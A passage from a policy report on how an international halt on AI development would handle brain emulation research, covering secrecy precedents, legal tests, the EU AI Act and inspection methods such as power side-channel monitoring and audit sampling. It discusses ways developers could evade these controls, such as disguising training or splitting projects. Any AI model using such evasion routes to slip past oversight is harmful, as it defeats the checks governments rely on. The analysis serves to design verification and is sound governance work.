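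Computer chips would have a similar role under a halt. A learning rule is of little use for building superintelligence without enough chips to run it, and inspectors can count chips. But the most dangerous kind of rule would greatly reduce the number of chips needed, which would weaken the physical controls and give people a reason to evade them.

The Restricted Data system has one feature worth copying. A federal agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, decides day to day where the boundary lies, so researchers can ask it about unclear cases. Scher and colleagues would give this job to their proposed Research Controls division.

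### Patents and cryptography

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. When somebody applies for a patent on an invention with military uses, a US agency can order them not to publish, sell or even use it. According to Scher and colleagues, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for inventions related to cryptography.

In 1978 the government issued a patent secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. The law also affects only people who apply for patents, so a scientist can publish first, and a company can keep an invention as a trade secret.

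If Flourish found a core algorithm, it would have commercial reasons to keep the details a trade secret while using them in its own products. A rule that only forbade publication would require what the company probably wanted to do anyway. Restraining companies therefore depends on the ban on use, while the main concern with universities is publication.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also worried about academic papers. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that researchers might break arms-export rules by presenting work on cryptography at an international conference. The researchers took legal advice and presented their work. In 1981 a committee of academics and NSA officials proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the agency before publication and could refuse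 any changes it requested.

Voluntary review caused much less conflict than secrecy orders, but it worked only with willing authors. The government meanwhile used export rules to slow the spread of cryptographic products until 1996, by which time the ideas behind them had been public for about twenty years.

A secret of this kind may last only a few years before others make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages without the sender and receiver first sharing a secret key. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence services. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented essentially the same method in 1977, and it became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but after 1977 this concealed only the fact that he had invented the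 method first.

### Two flu papers

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. By then Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

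The board wanted the full papers to reach public-health officials and vaccine researchers, who could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains in the wild. But no system existed for deciding who qualified or sending them the details securely. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most of the experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it granted, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

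The researchers themselves paused this kind of work for a year, which was a more effective restriction than anything the two governments imposed on the papers. American policy has since moved towards controlling dangerous experiments before they begin. A 2024 policy required institutions with federal funding to assess certain experiments in advance and plan how to communicate the results. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend funding for dangerous research on pathogens and write a stricter policy. Under the order, a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years.

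Funding conditions avoid most of the legal trouble over censorship because scientists agree to them when they accept the money. They would work well for university brain research, which depends on public grants, but would have no effect on a company with $500 million from private investors. Governments would have to regulate companies such as Flourish directly.

### Withheld weaknesses in encryption

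On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

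This is encouraging in one way, because a second government could confirm the result without the methods becoming public. But if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may do so soon. Secrecy is useful here because it gives organisations time to switch to the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which the companies say are not affected. There would be no such remedy for a learning rule, so governments would have to keep it secret for as long as the halt lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

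### What to publish, share or withhold

A halt could divide the results of emulation research according to how much they would help an AI developer and whether anyone could still contain them:

| Result | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worm and fly connectomes | Publish | They are already public |
| Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Publish | They may help AI safety and medicine |
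| Measurements of plasticity in living tissue | Publish in most cases | Many laboratories do this work, and most of it has no use in AI |
| Maps of mammal cortex that include synapse chemistry | Share under licence | They may reveal how the cortex learns |
| Trained models of mammal brains, and new ways to train them | Share under licence | Others could adapt them for AI |
| A learning rule that greatly reduces the data or computation AI needs | Withhold | A few people could use it with modest equipment |
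| The parameters of a human emulation | Withhold | They are a copy of a person |

Publishing the fly maps gives away very little. The FlyWire project already offers its connectome of the female fly's brain free online, and it lists Google and Amazon among its funders. Marblestone and Payne's mammal maps would have to be split, with the deep-brain circuits open to everyone and a detailed map of the cortex available only to approved laboratories. That would disappoint researchers who want to trace connections between the cortex and the deep brain.

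A system for licensed sharing has to be working before anyone makes an alarming discovery, as the flu papers showed. Each laboratory could agree to keep the data on approved computers, use it only to train models of the animal it came from, and let officials read papers before publication. Officials would need a deadline for replying, or a slow review would amount to a ban. The rules should also make it hard to refuse a licence to competent critics of the original work, because they are the most likely to find mistakes in it.

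A more basic problem with withholding learning rules is that nobody can tell from an experiment on a mouse whether a rule would improve AI. Somebody would have to train an artificial network with the rule to find out, which is the research that the halt is supposed to prevent. Officials would have to either classify papers by guesswork or run these tests themselves and build up a collection of dangerous algorithms.

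Restricting tests of the brain's learning rules on general tasks, such as language or programming, would work better than restricting papers about those rules. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. They ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and let most others continue with precautions. Under a similar rule for brain research, anyone could measure and publish how synapses change, but only licensed laboratories could test a new learning rule on general tasks. Neuroscientists could still test it in a model of the animal they study, on tasks that animal performs.

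Even so, a neuroscientist might discover by accident that a rule worked dangerously well. Article IX of the draft agreement requires each country to have a secure way of reporting and containing such discoveries, and to pass the reports to the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. Unless the system limited who could read the reports, it would give the discovery to the governments most interested in having it. A report could describe what the rule did and leave out how it worked, but rival governments would then have to trust the country that had the details.

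The scientist would also need a reason to report the discovery. Reporting it could mean leaving the most important result of a career unpublished, and perhaps stopping work on the subject. Scher and colleagues mention a centre, founded in 1994, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A halt could include a similar programme, along with confidential prizes and a promise of later public credit, which Cocks waited 24 years to receive.

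### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy would make brain research less reliable. Dhawan was able to find faults in the fly vision model, and Bertram and colleagues in the mouse foundation model, because the developers had released both models. A small group with security clearances would probably have missed some of these problems. A weakness in cryptography is easier to check confidentially, since a few experts can follow the mathematics. Checking a claim about how the brain learns may require other laboratories to repeat months of animal experiments.

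American law would also limit a government's power to suppress these discoveries. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the government could not require people to get a licence before publishing encryption software, although the court later withdrew the opinion and never settled the question. A ban on publishing an equation about synapses would face at least as much resistance. Conditions on grants, data access and the use of large computers would be much easier to defend.

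Thousands of neuroscientists study plasticity, often to understand dementia or epilepsy, and they would continue under almost any version of a halt. If one laboratory hid a learning rule, another could find it within a few years, as happened with GCHQ's encryption method. The second laboratory might be in a country outside the agreement, and its staff might not recognise what they had found until they had published it.

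## Which legal tests would sort these cases

Licences, secrecy rules and shared laboratories all depend on an earlier decision about which projects are brain research and which are AI development. A law could decide this in at least six ways:

| Test | How a statute might put it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A model is exempt if at least 90% of its parameters are measurements of the brain it represents. | Records that trace each parameter back to the tissue |
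| Fidelity | A model is exempt if it predicts, to a set accuracy, activity in that brain that its makers did not use to fit it. | Recordings that the makers set aside before fitting |
| Process | A model is exempt if its training used less than 10^22 FLOP and its only objective was to trace brain tissue, match brain activity or do what the copied circuit does in the animal. | Training code, data and computing records |
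| Capability | No exemption covers a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. | Results of standard tests run by outsiders |
| Purpose | A model is exempt if its makers built it and use it only for scientific research. | Research plans, contracts and a record of what they did with the results |
| Permission | A model is exempt if it is on an official list or its makers hold a licence. | The list or the licence |

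The numbers are only examples, but any statute would need some.

### Is it really a copy of a brain?

The origin test is appealing because a chatbot has no measured parameters and would clearly fail it. But the result depends on how officials count parameters, as the fly vision model showed. Some of that model's fixed parameters are guesses, and the numbers in the neuron equation of Shiu's simulated fly brain are neither measured nor fitted, so the law would also need a rule for assumed values.

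A percentage is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company attached a language model with 100 billion trained parameters to a mouse emulation with a trillion measured ones. The combination would be 91% measured and would pass. The law could prevent this by applying the test separately to each part of a system.

For fidelity, a legislator might start with a scientific definition of emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must:

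- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit, as the integrate-and-fire equation does;
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The criteria leave out plasticity, although Schons, one of the report's authors, thinks any viable emulation needs it. A frozen emulation could therefore qualify, and a law using these criteria would not push laboratories to add learning. The criteria also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave.

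None of the models described so far clearly meets all five criteria. Shiu's fly brain model comes closest, but it distinguishes little more than excitatory and inhibitory cells. The mouse cortex model on Fugaku has statistical wiring. The fly vision model covers only part of the brain, and its neurons do not spike, which puts them below point neurons on Zanichelli and colleagues' scale. Counting the lack of spiking against the model is rather unfair, since many of the real cells do not spike either. An exemption for minimal emulations alone would exclude all the research that might lead to one.

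The definition is unsettled in other ways. The full report calls a model "whole brain" if it has 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A statute would also need a standard for accuracy, which the minimum does not cover.

No such standard exists yet. Comparing a model with new recordings is not enough, because the mouse foundation model does well on this without copying a single neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want verification to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. Asterisk's *We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a simulated worm should react like a real one when poked or exposed to light, and should not drift from the animal's behaviour over time. Such tests would separate the two kinds of model better. A scientist can silence one neuron in a fly and in its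 emulation and compare what happens to the others, whereas silencing one in the foundation model would change nothing else.

A government would most want this evidence for human emulations, but too little of it exists. The best recordings of a larval zebrafish cover about 80% of its brain, while single-cell recordings from people come only from patients and sample tiny regions. Nobody could therefore use this method to show that a whole human emulation was faithful. Officials would have to rely on the donor's behaviour and memories, which a good imitation might also reproduce.

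### What the EU's AI Act would make of these models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI products and does not halt AI development. But it already has a definition of AI, research exemptions and a computation threshold, so we can check how such wording applies to brain models.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. Adapting after deployment is optional, so an emulation can qualify with or without plasticity. Even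 a biological system can count as machine-based if it provides computing capacity.

Inference is the element that matters most for brain models. Under the European Commission's reading, a system meets this element only if its developers built it using machine learning or by encoding knowledge from which it can reason. Software that only follows rules written by people is outside the definition. So are some physics simulations that use machine learning to estimate parameters for an established model, such as a weather model that approximates the behaviour of clouds.

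Shiu's simulated fly is probably outside too. Nobody trained it, and its neuron equation is standard. Its wiring came from a fly rather than from rules that people wrote, but the closest comparison in the guidelines is still the weather model. Software with trained components helped trace the neurons and predict the signs of their connections, and the results went into an established equation.

Lappalainen and colleagues could make the same argument about their connectome-constrained network, because they used machine learning to find 734 numbers for a well-known equation. However, the European Commission justifies such exclusions by the systems' limited capacity to analyse patterns. This network learned from film clips to analyse patterns of motion, so it is probably an AI system. The mouse foundation model is clearly one, because it learned from data to make predictions. A segmentation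 network would also qualify, because the guidelines give image classifiers trained on labelled pictures as an example.

The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act, so a broad definition of "AI system" has little effect in EU law. Under a halt on AI development, meeting that definition could make a project illegal.

The definition works worst for a human emulation built entirely from measurements. Its makers would not have used machine learning to produce its abilities, because the learning took place in the donor's brain. A lawyer could argue that it is not an AI system, although it would be far more capable than any model that is one. A court might stretch the definition to include it, as the law lords did for cloned embryos, but the drafters of a halt should not rely on that.

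### A research exemption written for products

Article 2(6) of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* gives respect for the freedom of science as one reason for these exemptions. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but left both exemptions and the definition of an AI system unchanged.

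All current brain models would be exempt if laboratories built and used them only for research. But according to the rest of the recital, on the AI Act Explorer site, other AI systems that scientists use remain under the Act. A segmentation network made for connectomics would therefore be exempt, while a commercial AI agent that did the same proofreading would not.

The word "sole" would make it harder for useful work to qualify. A hospital that modelled a patient's epileptic tissue to plan an operation would be using the model for treatment as well as research. Meta's model of human brain responses would also be hard to call solely scientific, because the company also hopes to improve AI.

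A halt could not copy these exemptions unchanged, because research is how companies develop more capable AI. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines how companies use unreleased models internally, for instance to design better models. Pistillo argues that the Act may cover such a model even if the company never sells it, because putting a system into service can include supplying it for one's own use. The company could reply that the model exists only for scientific research and development, and whether the Act covers internal use is unsettled. Under a halt with the same exemption, a company could make the same reply, and the exemption would then protect the work that the halt was meant to stop.

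The Act can regulate research lightly because much of the harm it addresses begins when people use a product. The danger that a halt is meant to prevent could begin earlier, when a model finishes training or when somebody discovers how to train a better one.

### A threshold with exceptions

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risks, and its developer has further duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, full enforcement, including fines, begins on 2 August 2026.

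The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The draft agreement to halt AI would require approval from 10^22, so it would cover models of a size that the Commission chose to exclude.

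None of the animal models comes near the EU threshold, and a much larger one would probably be out of scope too. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to model weather or physical systems, which is out of scope because it cannot generate language and does only a narrow set of tasks. A mouse brain model trained with that much compute would be a close equivalent. The draft agreement, by contrast, would forbid one trained with any more.

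The criterion also has exceptions, which exclude large models that turn out to be narrow and include small ones that turn out to be general. A human emulation would need the second exception to qualify as general-purpose, because it might have used no training computation. It would also have to count as an AI model in the first place.

Relative limits fit emulation badly, as another EU rule shows. The European Commission explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was built from measurements, without any training computation, even the smallest adjustment would exceed that limit.

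### Six cases, six tests

The table below applies the six tests to four kinds of current research, to a human emulation, and to the fly network that Cho and colleagues trained to add. The addition network is harmless, but a halt would need to be able to stop a much larger version of it. "Pass" means the test favours permitting the work.

| Case | Origin | Fidelity | Process | Capability | Purpose | Permission |
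|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | Fail | Does not apply | Pass | Pass | Pass | Easy to list |
| Fly vision model | Depends on the count | Partial pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Easy to list |
| Mouse foundation model | Fail | Pass on recordings, fail on disturbances | Pass | Pass | Pass for university work | Licence above a set size |
| Shiu's simulated fly brain | Pass | Pass for simple reflexes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Easy to list |
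| Fly network trained to add | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Arguable | Licence |
| Faithful human emulation | Pass | Pass, but hard to prove | Depends on whether its learning counts | Fail | Depends on the owner | Licence |

Only Shiu's simulated fly would have a good chance of qualifying if a project had to pass every test. If passing one test were enough, all six projects would qualify, including the human emulation.

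Tests of origin and capability sort the human emulation and the segmentation network in opposite ways. The ideal human emulation takes every parameter from tissue and can do whatever its donor could do. A segmentation network contains nothing from a brain except what it learned from pictures of one, and it can only trace cells. Origin therefore shows whether a project counts as emulation, which matters if companies are misusing the name, but it is a poor guide to danger.

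A fidelity test has a similar limit, because it is useful for safety only if the original would be safe to copy and run on a computer. A faithful copy of a fly can do only what a fly does, so for small animals greater fidelity is reassuring. A more faithful copy of a human, however, is closer to having full human intelligence.

The capability test is the most direct, but its result depends partly on whether an emulation can form new memories. Pistillo cites a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". A faithful emulation of an AI researcher would meet it from the first day if the emulation kept the brain's plasticity. A frozen copy of the same person might answer questions well but fail a week-long project because it could not remember the previous day's work. Officials would also have to decide whether cost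 matters, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that emulations will be too expensive to compete with purpose-built AI. But if the law took cost into account, making the software more efficient could make a lawful emulation illegal, even if the emulated mind stayed the same.

None of the six tests would reliably catch a discovery about how the cortex learns, since a neuroscientist could make such a discovery with a small, faithful model of mouse tissue that passed them all.

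### Which combinations work

A government that wants to protect only genuine emulation might require a system to pass both the origin and fidelity tests. This would stop an AI company from calling a trained network an emulation. But it would permit too much, because a faithful human emulation would be exempt. It would also forbid too much, including the segmentation networks that researchers need to build such an emulation. The foundation model would fail the origin test, and the fly vision model might too.

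A test that combines process and capability, roughly as the EU does for general-purpose models, would do much better. It would permit all four kinds of present research and prohibit the human emulation. Its main weakness is timing. A government that waited for a capable model would find out too late, as in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, while one that relied on low computation limits would forbid large mouse models that cannot do anything dangerous.

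A test that combined purpose and permission would resemble the British system for embryos. An official could refuse a project whose scale did not fit its stated aim, using the factors from the whaling case. The errors would depend mostly on the officials. Cautious officials would delay harmless work, and a company with a persuasive application might get a licence it should not have. Requiring a licence for every fly model would also waste the time of the few people who understand the field.

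The tests would work better in sequence. Small projects that pass the process test, including segmentation, the fly models and the present mouse foundation models, could go ahead without an application. The process test would apply to every trained part of a system, so that nobody could avoid the rules by building a language model into a mouse brain model. Larger projects, and those with other training objectives, would need a licence. Officials would then consider origin and fidelity as evidence that the applicant was really copying a brain. They could permit a mouse model that needed 10^23 FLOP, for example, if its makers had suitable recordings and had shown that a smaller model was not enough.

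Any model of a whole human brain would need a licence, however little training it involved, because the process test would allow almost any such model. The law could also presume that the model was capable, even if it barely functioned. This would deal with the timing problem, since officials would not have to wait for test results. They can predict what a successful copy could do from the donor's abilities, which is impossible for de novo AI.

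This sequence would still misclassify some cases. It would let a laboratory train a network with mouse wiring on decisions that mice make, as Dehghani and colleagues did, even if the laboratory's real aim was to design better AI. A developer could also evade it by dividing a large project into small ones, unless officials added up the computation. It would also require licences for laboratories that train models on human brain scans and the outputs of other neural networks, though their work is far from emulation, and a hospital might have to wait for permission to model a patient's tissue.

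Officials could correct the last two mistakes by adding such work to the list of exempt activities after seeing a few applications. Wrongly exempting work is harder to correct, because people would still know any training method developed under the exemption after it was withdrawn. That is a reason to start with a short list and lengthen it, provided officials have a deadline for answering applications.

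## How inspectors could check an emulation project

To gather evidence for a legal test of emulation, inspectors could monitor the project's computers, trace the model's parameters back to brain tissue, test the model on recordings its makers have never seen, and interview the staff. The draft agreement's most detailed rules cover computers, because AI chips are specialised, expensive and fairly easy to count.

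### What the draft lets inspectors see

Each government must make sure that clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s are in declared facilities. It must also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips in these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Article VII then allows continuous on-site checks using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitors built into the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Officials can also have the operator declare what the chips have been doing, then rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. If they still cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

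The sixteen-chip threshold is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Article VII also lets officials restrict how chips operate so that forbidden work is easier to recognise. They can slow the connections between groups of chips, because training requires constant exchange of updates between groups and running a finished AI model does not. They can also limit the precision of the numbers chips use, to separate AI from other computing. Both restrictions would affect brain models.

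### How a brain simulation differs from AI training

A good example of a brain simulation comes from Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They simulated the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface on four chips designed for machine learning. The model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, only 5% of the possible connections. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and a neuron fires 3.2 times a second on average, so the number firing in each step is about:

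77,169 × 3.2 × 0.0001 ≈ 25

Those 25 neurons send signals through fewer than 100,000 synapses, scattered across the chips' memory. The computer therefore does little arithmetic and spends most of its time finding and moving data. By contrast, AI training mostly multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, which AI chips do best.

Number formats differ less between brain emulation and AI development. AI developers use low-precision numbers to save time and memory, while Schöfmann and colleagues stored synapse strengths as 32-bit numbers. But 16-bit strengths also passed their accuracy tests and took half the memory. A rule requiring 32-bit numbers would slow AI training without stopping it, and would make large brain models harder to fit into memory.

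Slow connections would be a bigger problem for emulation. The chips have to exchange spikes at every step, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies this communication as the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons. In an example from Scher's 2025 talk, fast connections link chips within a group of 64, and slow ones link them to chips outside it. A mouse emulation might fit within one group. A human emulation would need thousands of chips, and connections slow enough to prevent training would probably cripple it.

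These differences mostly disappear when a laboratory fits a model. *Identifying multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with high-density extracellular voltage recordings* (2025) describes fitting detailed neuron models on an H100 with gradient-based methods. AI companies use the same kind of chip and mathematics. The simulator in *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) extends JAX, a standard AI framework, and its developers intend it for both fields.

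Measurements of the chips also reveal very little about the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, predicts that a model answering questions about sports would look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. A network training on mouse recordings would probably look like one training on text, so inspectors would have to examine the data itself.

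### What verification research can do so far

Measuring the power supply is a promising way to detect training, because an inspector can do it without trusting the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly by the distinctive electrical pattern of the parameter update at the end of each round. Some attempts to disguise training were harder to detect, but an additional check on the update caught most of them.

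None of the 25 other tasks was a brain simulation, so nobody has shown how this classifier would label a simulated cortex. The closest task was probably multiplication with a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros. An emulation with plasticity would be an especially unusual case, because it changes its synapses continually and might never produce the separate update that distinguishes training.

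*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on the same type of chip. Inspectors first record the permitted work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This approach would suit a frozen emulation that runs the same program for months.

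The method would work much less well for a laboratory that keeps changing its model. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A new neuron equation might cause similar false alarms, and inspectors would then have to make new recordings. The method also works best when none of the permitted work is training. A project with permission to fit its model should do so on separate chips or during a separate period, under closer supervision. Inspectors need to control how they make the reference recordings, because faulty ones can cause the monitor to miss training without warning.

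Both experiments used a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, but uses modelled power data. It also discusses other loads whose power use resembles that of training.

Inspectors can get more detail by rerunning part of the computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the developer regularly saves the parameters and a record of the data used, and an inspector replays parts of the training. Small rounding differences can make an honest rerun disagree with the original, so a dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors can reproduce AI inference down to the last bit. Brain modellers often accept a looser match. Schöfmann and colleagues, for example, checked their simulation against another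 program by comparing firing rates, correlations and the intervals between spikes. Inspectors should use the laboratory's own software and the same type of chip, and ask for an exact match wherever possible.

A successful rerun shows that a declaration is accurate, but the operator may have left something out of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on nuclear inspections, which check that declarations are both correct and complete. Power measurements help inspectors check completeness, as would a record of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for making such a record, but the device is still a schematic design.

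*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that all sides trusted to do the checking. Until both exist, inspectors would have to spend a lot of time on site.

### Tracing parameters back to the tissue

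Even perfect monitoring of chips could not show that a model came from a brain. To check this, an inspector could pick a random synapse in the model and find its entry in the connectome. The inspector would then open the original images, trace the two neurons far enough to confirm that they meet there, measure the synapse and recalculate its strength.

The images also have to come from a real brain. Imaging can destroy the tissue, so inspectors might need to attend some of the microscope sessions. The laboratory could also register a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file, as the microscope produced it. Any later change to the file would change the code.

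Inspectors would have to rely on samples, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. If a fraction f of the synapses have no genuine source, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen synapses, they would have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the model. They should sample each part of the system separately, because a small trained component could otherwise go unnoticed inside a large measured one. They would also need to know the map's normal error rate, since even maps made in good faith contain mistakes.

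Inspectors cannot trace fitted parameters back to tissue. They could fit the model again and compare the results, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings often do not determine a unique set of parameters. Two honest attempts could therefore produce different parameters. Inspectors would do better to replay parts of the original fitting and check that the only data used were recordings from the animal.

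This kind of audit would provide the evidence for an origin test and have the same limits as that test. It would easily expose a language model that a company was calling an emulation, but a human emulation could pass it.

### Testing the model on withheld recordings

To test fidelity, inspectors would need to be involved while the animal was still alive. They could supervise the recordings, give most of them to the laboratory and keep the rest. Once the laboratory had submitted its model, inspectors would give it the stimuli from the withheld recordings and compare its activity with the animal's. If the laboratory chose which recordings to withhold, inspectors would have to trust its records of which ones it had used for training. Such records can be incomplete, as Dhawan's difficulty in identifying the fly vision model's training clips shows.

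Some of the withheld recordings should show what happened when scientists used light to activate or silence particular neurons, since foundation models fail to predict this. Inspectors could also repeat the comparison with scrambled wiring, as researchers did for the simulated flies.

The field has no agreed standard of accuracy, so officials would have to set a pass mark before seeing the results. They should also limit the number of attempts, because a laboratory could use repeated scores to adjust its model to the hidden recordings.

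Even a good score would cover only the 1% to 2% of a mouse's neurons that the largest recordings include. A poor score would also be hard to interpret, because the first mouse emulations are likely to be bad even if their makers are honest.

### Talking to the researchers

Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers whose work is close to restricted subjects, with the researchers' own government allowed to observe. Officials could also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside selected organisations. The article's examples include "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research", a description that fits emulation well. Scher and colleagues compare the auditors to the two resident government inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

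An auditor who attended a laboratory's meetings could learn things that meters would not show, such as why the team kept one version of a model and discarded another. Emulation calls for keeping the version that better matches the mouse, so a team that kept one that learned faster than a mouse might be doing AI research. The auditor could also help the team report an accidental discovery through the secure system that Article IX requires.

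The emulation field is small enough for inspections to be practical. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 people work in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, which is similar to Scher and colleagues' estimate of the technical staff at leading AI companies. The difficulty is finding auditors who understand both brain modelling and AI and don't work for a competitor.

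In the 2025 talk, Scher called the proposed methods a "kitchen sink approach" and was unsure they would work. Scher also warned that tracking people is useful only while people do most of the research. If AI systems did it, inspectors would have to find out what those systems were working on, which Scher considers much harder.

### An audit of an invented mouse project

Suppose an institute wants to emulate the brain of one mouse. It declares 32 H100 chips, mainly because it needs their memory. By Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, the emulation needs one to two terabytes of memory but only about 10^14 FLOP per second. The institute has measured the synapses from images and will fit ten numbers for each of 5,000 cell types, or 50,000 in total. It plans to simulate 100 seconds of recorded activity 10,000 times, with the backward calculation tripling the work:

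10,000 × 100 × 10^14 × 3 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 3% of the reporting threshold and would take about five weeks at natural speed. The institute promises to keep the model frozen afterwards.

Inspectors should first check how the institute counted its computation. The estimate behind Schons's figure for a human brain assumes that every synapse updates at every step, and scaling it down to a mouse gives roughly 100 times the institute's count. On that basis, the fitting would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and need official approval.

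Inspectors should also note how much computation the cluster could do beyond what the project declared. At the rate assumed in the draft agreement, 32 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in less than four days, so a power monitor would be more useful than a camera. The inspectors also replay 200 random segments of the fitting, which gives them a 98% chance of catching a false record if 2% of the segments are false. They trace 300 synapses and test the model on an hour of withheld recordings.

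| Check | Expected from an honest project | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Power record | Five weeks of training, then none | Training continues after the fitting ends |
| Replayed fitting | Results match, and all data come from the mouse | Missing records or unrelated data |
| 300 synapses | About nine errors, scattered across the brain | Errors concentrated in one region |
| Withheld recordings | Better predictions than with scrambled wiring | No improvement over scrambled wiring, despite a lot of fitting |
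| Interviews | Accounts that agree with the records | Staff describe work that the institute did not declare |

Inspectors would expect nine errors if 3% of the map is wrong. They would find 18 or more by chance in fewer than one audit in a hundred. If they do find 18 and the errors are scattered, the most likely explanation is careless proofreading. If all 18 are in one region of cortex that contains about 6% of the brain's synapses, then nearly every synapse they checked there was wrong, and the institute probably never mapped that region.

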